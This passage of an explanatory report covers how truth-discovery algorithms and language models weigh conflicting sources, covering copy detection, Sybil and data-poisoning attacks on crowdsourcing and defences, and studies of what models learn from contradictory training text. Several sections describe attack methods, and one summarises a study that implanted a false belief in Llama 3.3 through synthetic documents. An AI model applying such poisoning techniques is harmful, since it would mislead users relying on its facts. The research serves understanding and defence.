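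Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows sources that are wrong more often than right. In a simplified version, a source is right either 90 or 10 percent of the time, and two listeners both give these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The source makes a claim to which one listener had given a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. It then makes a second claim, about which neither has any view. The doubtful listener's probability for the second claim falls from 0.5 to 0.30, because the source now seems more likely to be wrong than right. The other listener's rises to 0.80. Both heard the same testimony and followed Bayes' rule, yet they now disagree about the second claim. According to Collins and colleagues, the simulated groups that Olsson and Vallinder built on this model in 2013 typically polarised in this way.

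People update in the same direction, though less consistently. In one of Collins and colleagues' experiments, unexpected claims lowered a source's reliability rating by 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but in a repeat the drop was 0.2, too small to distinguish from no effect. Another experiment tested 416 people without mentioning reliability to them. In one story, participants read that a nurse had recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough, then rated the nurse's claim about a new heart medicine. Across several such stories, participants rated the later claim 0.64 points higher when the earlier one had been expected.

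The case for updating this way is that it uses real evidence. A listener whose beliefs are mostly right will mostly trust the right people. Further reports can also correct an initial error. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each new independent source that makes the unlikely claim triples the claim's odds, so five of them raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.96.

The case against joint estimation is that the listener never checks whether the claims are true. Participants in Collins and colleagues' study didn't know that the unexpected claims were false, so they trusted sources less based on what the paper calls a "likely track record". People can judge a source this way from almost any claim, but they get proof that a source was wrong much less often. In Olsson and Angere's model, a listener who expects a source to be wrong more often than right treats its true claims as evidence that they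 are false, so hearing more of them makes the error worse.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the listener remembers. If the unlikely claim in the first example turns out to be true, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.17 to 0.67, above its starting value. A listener who remembers only the low opinion of the source, and not the claim behind it, can't make that correction, and neither can a database that stores a reliability score without the claims it came from.

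## What happens when sources copy one another or coordinate?

ACCU rejected the year given by three of the five websites for the fifth bridge because those three had given different wrong years for other bridges. Suppose S3, S4 and S5 instead give the same false year for each bridge, while S1 and S2 still give the true one. Every bridge now has the three-to-two split that only bridge 5 had before. From a starting accuracy of 0.8, the first round gives each false year a probability of 0.98 and each true year 0.02. The algorithm therefore sets the accuracy of S3, S4 and S5 to 0.98 and that of S1 and S2 to 0.02.

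Further rounds reinforce this. In round two, support from S3 multiplies a year's score by about 400, while support from S1 multiplies it by 0.25, which makes the year less probable than one that no source gave. The accuracies settle at almost exactly 1 and 0. Adding a prior of four imaginary right answers and one wrong one stops them at 0.9 and 0.4, but the false years still score highest.

ACCU could reach the true years from a better starting point, but that solution would score lower than the false one. If S1 and S2 are the inaccurate sites, there are ten wrong answers, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being that particular year, which gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the other three are inaccurate, there are fifteen wrong answers and the probability is 10⁻¹⁵. The false solution fits the claims 100,000 times better because ACCU treats every matching error as a coincidence.

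Matching errors on the web are often not coincidences. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as examples of false stories that spread across many sources.

### How shared errors reveal copying

In the 2009 paper that introduced ACCU, Dong and colleagues look for copying by comparing sources in pairs. A question has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will often both give the true answer but seldom make the same mistake. The table shows the probability of each outcome for one data item, assuming both sources have an accuracy of 0.8, there are ten false values, and a copier copies 80 percent of its values.

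| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

If two independent sources each err with probability 0.2, both err with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their errors match one time in ten, they make the same error with probability 0.004. If one source instead copies the other 80% of the time, it copies an error with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. When it doesn't copy, the two can still make the same error by chance, which adds 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0008, for a total of 0.1608.

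Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios across all the items that both sources cover. Suppose the prior probability that one of two sites copies the other is 0.2, and the sites share two errors and disagree on three items. The odds of copying are then 0.25 × 40² × 0.2³, or about 3.2 to 1, so the two shared errors outweigh the three disagreements.

Shared truths are weak evidence of copying, but they add up. If two sources each have an accuracy of 0.8, ten shared truths with no disagreements multiply the odds of copying by about 6, because independent sources with that accuracy would normally disagree on more than a third of items. If both sources have an accuracy of 0.99, each shared truth multiplies the odds by only 1.008.

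The ratio of 40 also depends on errors being spread evenly over the false values. If half of all errors on a bridge's date are the same slip, such as 1927 for 1972, and the rest are spread evenly, the ratio falls to about 15. Dong and colleagues describe a version of their model that allows for such common mistakes.

### Discounting copied votes

A copier may still check some values or add its own, so Dong and colleagues reduce its vote instead of discarding it. They count the sources that support a value one at a time and multiply each source's vote by 1 − cP for every supporter already counted, where c is the copying rate and P is the probability that the two sources are linked. With a copying rate of 0.8, three sources that are certainly linked count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes. This approximation avoids having to consider every possible pattern of who copied from whom, and it overstates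 the exact count by at most half.

In their example, five sources name the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, another is right about three, and the other three largely copy one another. A majority vote gets three researchers wrong, including Halevy, whom the two better sources place at Google and the copiers place at UW. The two better sources disagree about two other researchers, so the algorithm gives them a 0.87 probability of being linked, compared with 0.99 for the copiers. Google therefore gets 1.30 votes and UW 1.24. Once the algorithm accepts Google, every value the two better sources share counts as true, so their probability of being linked falls to 0.18 and Google's count rises to 1.85.

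The algorithm has to check for copying from the first round. Otherwise the copied values win the first vote and are taken as true, and sharing true values is hardly evidence of copying. The remaining error in the example is the employer of one researcher, on which the two better sources disagree. Weighting the sources by accuracy corrects this error in round four.

Copy detection doesn't recover the correct years for the altered bridges, because S1 and S2 never disagree. Before the algorithm knows which years are true, both groups look equally likely to be copying, and the larger one wins by 1.24 votes to 1.20. A lower probability of copying would not change the winner, since a third site always adds something to its group's count. After that round, the algorithm takes the false years as true. The honest sites, S1 and S2, then appear to share five errors, which makes them look like the copiers,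 while the other three appear to share five truths. The count becomes about 2.2 to 1.2.

Real sources usually make enough separate mistakes for the method to work. Dong and colleagues tested it on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the author lists of 100 books against their covers.

| Method | Correct author lists (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
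| Majority vote | 71 | 0.2 |
| Source accuracy only | 79 | 1.1 |
| Copy detection only | 83 | 28.3 |
| Both | 87 | 185.8 |

Ten bookstores each appeared to have more than ten copiers. A vote among just those bookstores was right on only 58 percent of the books, so being widely copied is a poor sign of accuracy. In a simulation where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a plain vote, because the weights amplified the copied errors.

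### Why the web is too large for pairwise checks

The original method compares every pair of sources on every item they share, and repeats this every round. The 5.6 million websites that KBT scored form about 16 trillion pairs. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports that these comparisons made truth discovery 10 to 100 times slower even with 55 sources and 16,000 items.

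Their faster method lists the sources that give each value and starts with the values most likely to be false. It ignores pairs of sources that share no suspicious value and stops examining a pair when the evidence is strong enough. In their example about state capitals, two shared errors were enough to identify a pair of copiers that agreed on four of five states. The method made copy detection 100 to 1,000 times faster.

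Still, their tests covered at most 3,182 bookstores, while KBT covered about 1,800 times as many websites. Small sources are a separate problem that faster computing can't solve. In the smaller of their two bookstore datasets, 85 percent of the stores listed no more than 1 percent of the books, so many pairs of copiers may share too few errors to reveal the copying.

### Many identities and borrowed trust

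Unlike an ordinary copier, an adversary has a reason to prefer a particular wrong answer and can run many accounts or websites that appear unrelated, as real propaganda networks do. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It defeats a majority vote once the false identities outnumber the honest sources on the question it targets.

Copy detection makes the attack harder when the identities are too similar. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources and added a group that gave the same false answer to chosen questions. When the members copied everything from one leader, even 1,000 of them couldn't change one answer. When they resembled one another less, six were enough. A group whose leader was accurate on all other questions needed only four members to change one answer, but more than 700 to change five. Each additional lie is another shared error that can be evidence of copying,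 so the defence works much better against a broad campaign than against a single false claim.

Accuracy weighting creates a different weakness, because a source can earn trust on easy questions and then lie on another. Suppose two sources that have been right on 99 percent of questions tell the same lie. With ten possible false values, ACCU gives each a factor of 990. Their combined factor is 980,100, which outweighs the 64,000 of three honest sources that are each 80 percent accurate. It would take four such honest sources to overrule them. A source can also gain this kind of trust unintentionally, as when a film website raises its KBT score by listing the language of every film.

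Researchers have studied how malicious sources disguise themselves mainly in crowdsourcing. Dawid and Skene's method gives a low reliability score to workers who always contradict the majority, so they lose most of their influence. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) designed an attack in which malicious workers agree with the other workers on questions where they are unlikely to change the result. This raises their reliability scores and gives them more influence on questions where the other workers are more evenly split.

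Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested a similar attack on numerical answers. In one dataset, 38 people rated the emotion in texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers added four malicious workers, about 10 percent of the new total, which meant roughly one bad rating for every ten honest ones. The average squared change in CRH's estimates for the targeted texts was 93.69, equivalent to a shift of about 10 points. When a fifth of the workers were malicious, CRH gave them higher weights than it gave the honest workers.

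These attacks assume the attacker knows the algorithm and everyone else's answers. That is unlikely on a private labelling platform, but Fang and colleagues note that some sources' answers are public, such as competing weather forecasts. Their attack was weaker when the attacker saw only some of the honest answers, but it usually still did more damage than simpler attacks.

### Defences in crowdsourcing

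One of the two defences Fang and colleagues propose sorts the answers to each question by value, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average in each group, and uses the median of those averages. A few extreme answers can distort only one or two groups. With 30 percent malicious workers, the average squared change on temperature forecasts was still 14.57, equivalent to a shift of nearly 4 degrees.

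The other defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the damage further, but it requires knowing how many malicious workers there are. It may also remove an honest expert, since someone who is right when most others are wrong can have a large effect on the estimates.

Other defences use information besides the answers themselves. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, mention network addresses and the connections between accounts as ways to find identities that share a controller. They consider crowdsourcing more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary machine learning, partly because there are no known answers to learn from.

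*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that groups workers who give similar answers, then tests each group with questions whose answers are known. Grouping reduces the number of test questions needed, because if 100 accounts always give the same answers, checking one account checks them all. Honest workers also tend to agree, so similarity alone does not prove fraud. A second method in the survey hides the test questions among ordinary ones, since an attacker who recognised them could answer them correctly and lie elsewhere.

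Even hidden anchors are poor protection against a single lie. If a group lies on one question in 1,000, the probability that none of 20 randomly chosen anchors is a question it lies on is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent. The only sure way to catch that lie is to check the claim itself.

### What any defence has to assume

The altered bridges show why an algorithm can't tell from the claims alone which sites are honest. In one possible case, S1 and S2 are honest, and the other three sites have agreed on a false year for each bridge. In another, S3, S4 and S5 are honest, and S1 and S2 have agreed on the false years. Both cases produce the same table of claims, so an algorithm that receives only this table must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Adding more bridges doesn't help, because the coordinated sites can agree on false years for those too.

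Occasional independent mistakes don't reliably distinguish honest sources from a coordinated group, because the group can scatter a few mistakes among its claims and very accurate honest sources make hardly any. A defence against coordination therefore needs an assumption or some evidence from outside the claims.

One option is to assume a limit on the share of bad sources. If fewer than half of the five sites are dishonest, the three that agree must include an honest one, and their answer is right as long as honest sites don't make mistakes. Most truth discovery methods rely on something like this. Berti-Équille, in *Truth Discovery*, calls the assumption of a mostly honest majority an important limitation, and reports that most methods do rather badly when most sources are unreliable. Such a limit is also hard to justify on the open web, where one person can create any number of sites.

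Making identities expensive or difficult to establish helps justify the limit. A platform can charge for accounts or verify who owns them, and a truth discovery system can give little weight to new websites. The cost has to be high compared with what the attacker stands to gain. If a convincing website costs $100, a thousand of them cost $100,000, which would deter a prankster but not necessarily a government.

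Methods that start from trusted sources avoid counting identities. TrustRank, a 2004 method for fighting web spam, starts with a small set of pages that people have judged good and passes trust from them along links. Fake pages that link only to one another receive no trust, however many there are. EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, combines users' ratings of one another and weights each user's ratings by how trusted that user is. In every round, it returns part of the trust to a few users chosen in advance, so a group whose members praise only one another can't keep accumulating it.

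Both methods depend heavily on the starting set. An attacker who gets a link from a trusted page gains some of its trust, while an accurate website that no trusted page leads to gets none. Links and ratings also measure approval rather than accuracy. PageRank, for example, gave gossip sites high scores. The closest equivalent for truth discovery is to hold the accuracy of a few well-checked sources fixed. In the altered example, an independent check showing that S1 is accurate would be enough to reverse the result on all five bridges, provided S1 is honest about bridges nobody has checked.

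### Errors that language models share

Websites can now share errors without copying one another or coordinating. If ten sites publish the same language model's wrong date for a little-known bridge, ACCU counts ten votes for it. If the model is right about most well-known facts, the sites will already have high accuracy scores. This unintentionally has the same effect as camouflage.

Using different models only partly protects against shared errors, because the models learn from much of the same text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models got 51 of the same items wrong. If nine independent judges were each wrong 30 percent of the time, they would all be wrong on only about two items in 100,000. Some of the overlap comes from hard or badly labelled items, but errors that coincide this often aren't independent.

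Such correlation quickly reduces the value of extra votes. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of r, then by a standard formula n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two, the number in the paper's title, when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones.

Those figures come from models judging test items, so they can't show how often web pages share a model's errors. The overlap could be smaller on the web, because people give models different instructions and documents, and some correct the results. It could also be larger if many sites use the same model. To measure this directly, researchers could ask several models for facts with known answers, then compare how often the models give the same wrong answers with how often those answers appear on recent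 web pages.

Copy detection could help here, since it responds to shared errors whatever their cause. For two sources with an accuracy of 0.95 and the same settings as before, a shared error is about 160 times more likely if they are linked. But sources that accurate make few errors, and a typical page states only a few facts, so two pages will rarely share an error. If a publisher discloses which model wrote its pages, a system could treat that model as one source across all the sites that use it. The system would then have far more claims to estimate the model's accuracy from, although a page the model based on a good document could be more reliable than one it wrote from memory.

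## What does a language model learn from training texts that contradict each other?

Training a language model on the five bridge websites only adjusts its parameters to make the next token on each page more probable, without ever calculating how accurate each website is. This might still indirectly favour true claims, and researchers have tested this by training models on texts designed to contradict each other.

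In the simplest case, what a model learns follows from how training scores its predictions. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose three pages date a bridge to 1931 and one dates it to 1913, in otherwise identical sentences, and each year is a single token. If the model gives 1931 a probability of q and 1913 the rest, its average loss is −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.75, the share of pages that give 1931. At q = 0.99 the average loss is about twice as high, 1.16 instead of 0.56, because the loss on the page that gives 1913 is very high.

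The baseline is a model that reproduces the frequencies of the competing answers, whether or not they are true. Ten texts from one source count as much as ten texts from different sources. A model can depart from this baseline if something else in the text, such as the website's name, helps predict which answer comes next, or if the right answers are easier to learn because they follow a rule.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models for traces of both conflicting answers. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as their university. When the model was asked for that fact, its predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers, but less certain again in the last eight. In a copy trained on one biography per person,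 certainty kept rising. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues found no component that resolves such conflicts in general, and suggest that the model stores the competing answers separately.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether right answers are easier to learn. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on these texts, so they had no other knowledge of mathematics. The errors were random in one version of the texts, and in another a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

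The table shows the probability of the correct solution divided by the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one the program could have written. In the version with random errors, there were 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model that reproduced the frequencies would score 50 percent.

| Parameters | Random errors (%) | One false rule (%) | One false rule, equal lengths (%) |
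|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has a nine-point advantage over random errors. A second set of problems from a different generator gave almost the same result, 59.4 percent. Against one false rule, the correct solution has no advantage at any model size. Its share is slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. To remove this difference, the last column includes only problems whose solutions have equal lengths.

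Small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so the low scores of the smaller models with random errors don't mean that they favoured falsehoods. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model still gave about 36 percent of the probability to wrong answers, compared with 0.3 percent for the largest.

An intuitive explanation is that a correct method helps predict thousands of solutions, while a random error helps predict only the text it appears in. A false rule applied consistently is as useful for prediction as the true one. Krestnikov began with a more specific hypothesis, that training favours whichever set of answers can be described more briefly, but the two experiments designed to confirm it did not. In one exception to the main result, the false rule only added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation,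 and the correct solution got 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it isn't yet clear which consistent errors training will filter out.

### Why the usual test overstates the effect

Researchers usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the correct one gets the higher probability. By this measure, the 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4 percent with random errors, far above its 59.0 percent share. The comparison is unfair when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each of ten possible errors 5 percent. The correct solution then gets a higher probability than any single error, although the errors together are just as probable.

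Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows how large this distortion can be. Krestnikov replaced the single rule with two false rules, chosen at random for each problem. The score on the pairwise test rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48 percent. The first version of the paper used this rise as its main evidence that training filters out errors that are harder to describe, and Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

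How probability is divided among the errors still matters in practice. A model that always writes its most probable answer can be right just because the wrong answers split the remaining probability. With this method, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8 percent of new problems when trained with random errors and 35.5 percent when trained with the false rule. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution got 36.1 percent of the probability, well above the baseline of 20 percent.

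Being common raises the probability a model gives to a falsehood much more when the falsehood is consistent. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent followed it, the model did so in 90 percent of pairs. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one false solution.

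### Larger models and predictable errors

Krestnikov then trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against one false rule. Making the model seven times larger did not help it filter out the false rule.

These tests also included errors that looked varied but followed a hidden pattern. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten errors the program wrote. The correct solution's share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 percent, below the baseline. When the pattern depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn, the share rose to about 49 percent. Varied errors can therefore still go unfiltered if the model can predict them.

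The drop below 50 percent is harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the model still gave the correct solution almost twice as much probability as the particular error that the pattern selected. The rest of the probability went to other errors in the same family, so the model may have been less confident in its arithmetic. The two versions also used different problems, which weakens the comparison.

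Krestnikov repeated the consistent-falsehood experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the training text, he replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models with up to 86 million parameters again showed no preference for the original. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, which also learn from a much wider range of text that could contradict a false rule.

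### Learning which source to believe

Krestnikov's texts contained no sign of who had written each solution. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) added such a sign in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Their paper, which first appeared in 2023, was the first to show clearly that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to learn more from a source that has proved reliable.

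In the first stage, famous people received random aliases. A definition linked each alias to a name and began with one of two random tags, for example "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training texts contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as xyz's occupation (queen). Definitions with the first tag always agreed with these answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers described someone else.

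The second stage introduced new aliases with definitions but no questions or answers, so the tags were the only clue to which definitions were right. The researchers then asked the model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, about the new aliases. Its answers matched the definition more often when the definition carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with new tags and aliases each time. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned their reliability in the first stage.

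Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage of training changed how much the model learned in the second, although nobody had programmed this effect. The result resembles truth discovery. A web address at the start of a document could serve the same purpose as the tag.

The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It was also stronger when each parameter update used a smaller batch of examples. It disappeared when nearly all the examples were in one batch, but the model also answered worse in general, so batch size may not be the direct cause.

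The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag was right half the time, it made no difference. When the good tag was right 95 percent of the time and the bad one 5 percent, the model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones, even though the training answers showed which definitions were true. ACCU makes the same kind of mistake when an accurate source is wrong and an inaccurate one is right.

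One result doesn't fit this interpretation. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had not seen before the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag. If the model treated tags as accuracy scores, its results with the unknown tag should have fallen between those with the reliable and unreliable tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

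The mechanism is also uncertain. The researchers compared gradients, which show how each training example would change the parameters. Gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were more similar to those for the matching questions, so learning such a definition also improves the answers. This doesn't explain how the effect arises. The model might look up an alias's tag when it answers, but this is less likely because a simple classifier couldn't detect from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias.

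### Has the result held up?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect in three other language models, in a small one trained from scratch, and in an image classifier. They used artificial data throughout.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a closely related test on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, other training texts agreed with one of the two sources. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave TechNews's description of the remaining 20.

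| How often TechNews was right about the 40 chatbots (%) | How often the model followed TechNews on the other 20 (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

The model followed the better source almost every time, even when that source had been wrong in a quarter of cases. But all the texts were in a single training stage, so the test doesn't show that earlier training changed later learning. The model also only had to recall a description of a chatbot. When it had to behave like that chatbot, early results were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such findings as a form of inference, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because that would explain why its statements match the rest of the training data.

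In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more realistic documents. They generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture. The model then used the false temperature when writing software for an oven, and usually stuck to such claims when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much less stable.

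Slocum and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on paraphrases of a single description, and found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the model applied the claim so widely. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on documents that agree on a falsehood can often implant it, but doesn't test whether a model learns from a source's record, because the generated documents all supported the same claim. None of these experiments repeats the two-stage test on ordinary web pages, so the size of the effect in real pretraining is unknown.

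### Formal style as a sign of reliability

A model may also have learned from pretraining that some kinds of writing agree with other texts more often. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set of facts, and five in another style gave a conflicting set. After fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they counted how often it gave the first style's facts the higher probability.

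| First style | Second style | First style favoured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2 |

Krestnikov's objection to pairwise tests doesn't apply here, because each fact had exactly two equally common versions. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't just a match between the style of the test and the style of the training text. But it varied a lot between facts, with models favoring the newspaper version for 80 percent of birth dates and only 55 percent of employers. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, and two Chinese models also showed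 this preference.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features are typical of texts that agree with the rest of the data, and favour texts with those features. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported the first group nine times as often as the second. The others had only one biography from each group. The model came to favour the first group's facts about those people too. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, it showed almost no preference. The test sentences named no newspaper, so the source had affected which facts the model learned, not just how it answered questions about a particular newspaper.

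The preference for formal writing disappeared when the extra biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, and it reversed when they supported the novel versions nine times as often. This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can shape such preferences, although Li and colleagues didn't test this during pretraining.

Formal style is a reasonable clue to reliability as long as careful writers are right more often. But anyone can use a language model to turn a false claim into a well-spelled news report. The clue also depends on agreement with the majority rather than truth, so if most training texts on a subject repeat the same falsehood, the model could learn to favour the sources that are wrong.

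### Doing better than every source

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can't outperform its best source on average if it exactly reproduces an equal mixture of its sources and samples its answers with the probabilities it has learned. Its average score is then the average of its sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest.

Developers can change this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable answers. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable answer. If 40 percent of players choose the best move in a chess position and the rest divide equally among ten bad ones, a model that imitates them plays the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0, it almost always plays the best move, because that is the most common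 choice.

Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500, above everyone they had learned from. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding occasional blunders.

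The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker players make varied mistakes that cancel out, while the better players' moves are more alike. They confirmed that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can answer factual questions more accurately than the sources it was trained on. They simulated 100 sources that each knew a random 20 percent of the facts about an invented world and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the sources' writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the sources' 20 percent at a temperature of 1.

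When non-experts share a misconception, true statements can still outnumber false ones if experts write more about what they know. Suppose 10 experts are right 90 percent of the time on a subject, and 90 other people are right 5 percent of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake. If everyone writes in proportion to their accuracy, the experts write 9 statements for every 4.5 from the others, and true statements outnumber false ones by about 8.3 to 5.2. But if the others write even a quarter as often as they would about a subject they knew perfectly, they produce 22.5 statements, and false statements easily outnumber true ones.

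Abreu and colleagues tested this condition with sources that each knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts. With enough sources, the model's accuracy was almost perfect when the sources wrote mostly about what they knew, and it fell as they wrote more about other subjects. On the web, this condition probably holds better for topics that few non-specialists discuss than for popular controversies.

Models can also combine facts that no single source contains together. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two sources. A one-billion-parameter model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guess based on which words appeared together. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised its score to over 60 percent. Combining facts helps only if both are right, since the model has no separate check on either.

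### The five bridges as training text

At a low temperature, a model that learned only the frequencies in the original bridge table would give the same answers as a majority vote, which is right for the first four bridges and wrong for the fifth. Visible website names could change these answers if the rest of the training data agreed with S1 and S2 more often than with the others. Five bridges are probably too few to learn this from, since even GPT-3 had 40 chatbots for comparison.

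If S3, S4 and S5 agree on a false year every time, both effects favour the false years. Those years are more common, and the model could learn that the three sites' names predict what most texts say. ACCU fails for the same reason, but unlike an ordinary language model, it stores an estimated accuracy for each site that a developer can inspect and correct.

*REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that estimates each annotator's expertise along with the model's parameters. The method is told who gave each label but not which labels are right. It treats a label as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess, and gives the best prediction more weight for annotators with more expertise. This is close to GuessLCA, the earlier model in which a source either knows the answer or guesses. However, it doesn't describe the kind of mistake that Krestnikov's models failed to filter out,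 because an annotator who consistently follows a false rule isn't guessing at random.

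## Can pretraining data be filtered or labelled by source reliability?

A developer can try to limit the influence of unreliable sources before training starts by removing their documents or labelling each text with its source. Developers already filter heavily, and a few have tried labels, but almost none of this work uses an estimate of whether a source's claims are true.

### How developers choose text now

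The oldest filters are word lists and simple rules. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of web text from 2019, left out any page containing a word from a published list of obscenities (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*). Other rules remove pages with odd sentence lengths, missing punctuation or a lot of repetition. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using such rules to clean most of the corpus for a Chinese and English model with 1.9 billion parameters, to avoid the bias that a model-based filter can introduce.

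Deduplication removes exact copies, which are easy to find, as well as near-copies. To find near-copies, developers mostly use MinHash, which breaks each document into short runs of words and stores a short list of numbers computed from them as a fingerprint. The share of numbers that match between two fingerprints estimates how much the documents' runs overlap.

Classifiers then score what is left. FineWeb-Edu is a large collection of educational web pages. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a language model rate more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings and score the rest. Donaghy and colleagues kept only pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of that source, for a training mix of 450 billion tokens.

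Finally, developers set mixing weights, which determine how much text comes from each collection. Books, encyclopedias, papers and scientific material make up about a tenth of the Index model's text, and their share rises late in training. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a method of searching for good weights and applies it to text that had also passed a perplexity filter. Such a filter scores a document by how well a small model predicts it. A common falsehood in ordinary prose is easy to predict, so the filter is unlikely to remove it.

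Outsiders can rarely check the results of filtering or labelling pretraining data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 language model releases and found that only three met their standard for disclosing which domains the training text came from.

### What a quality score measures

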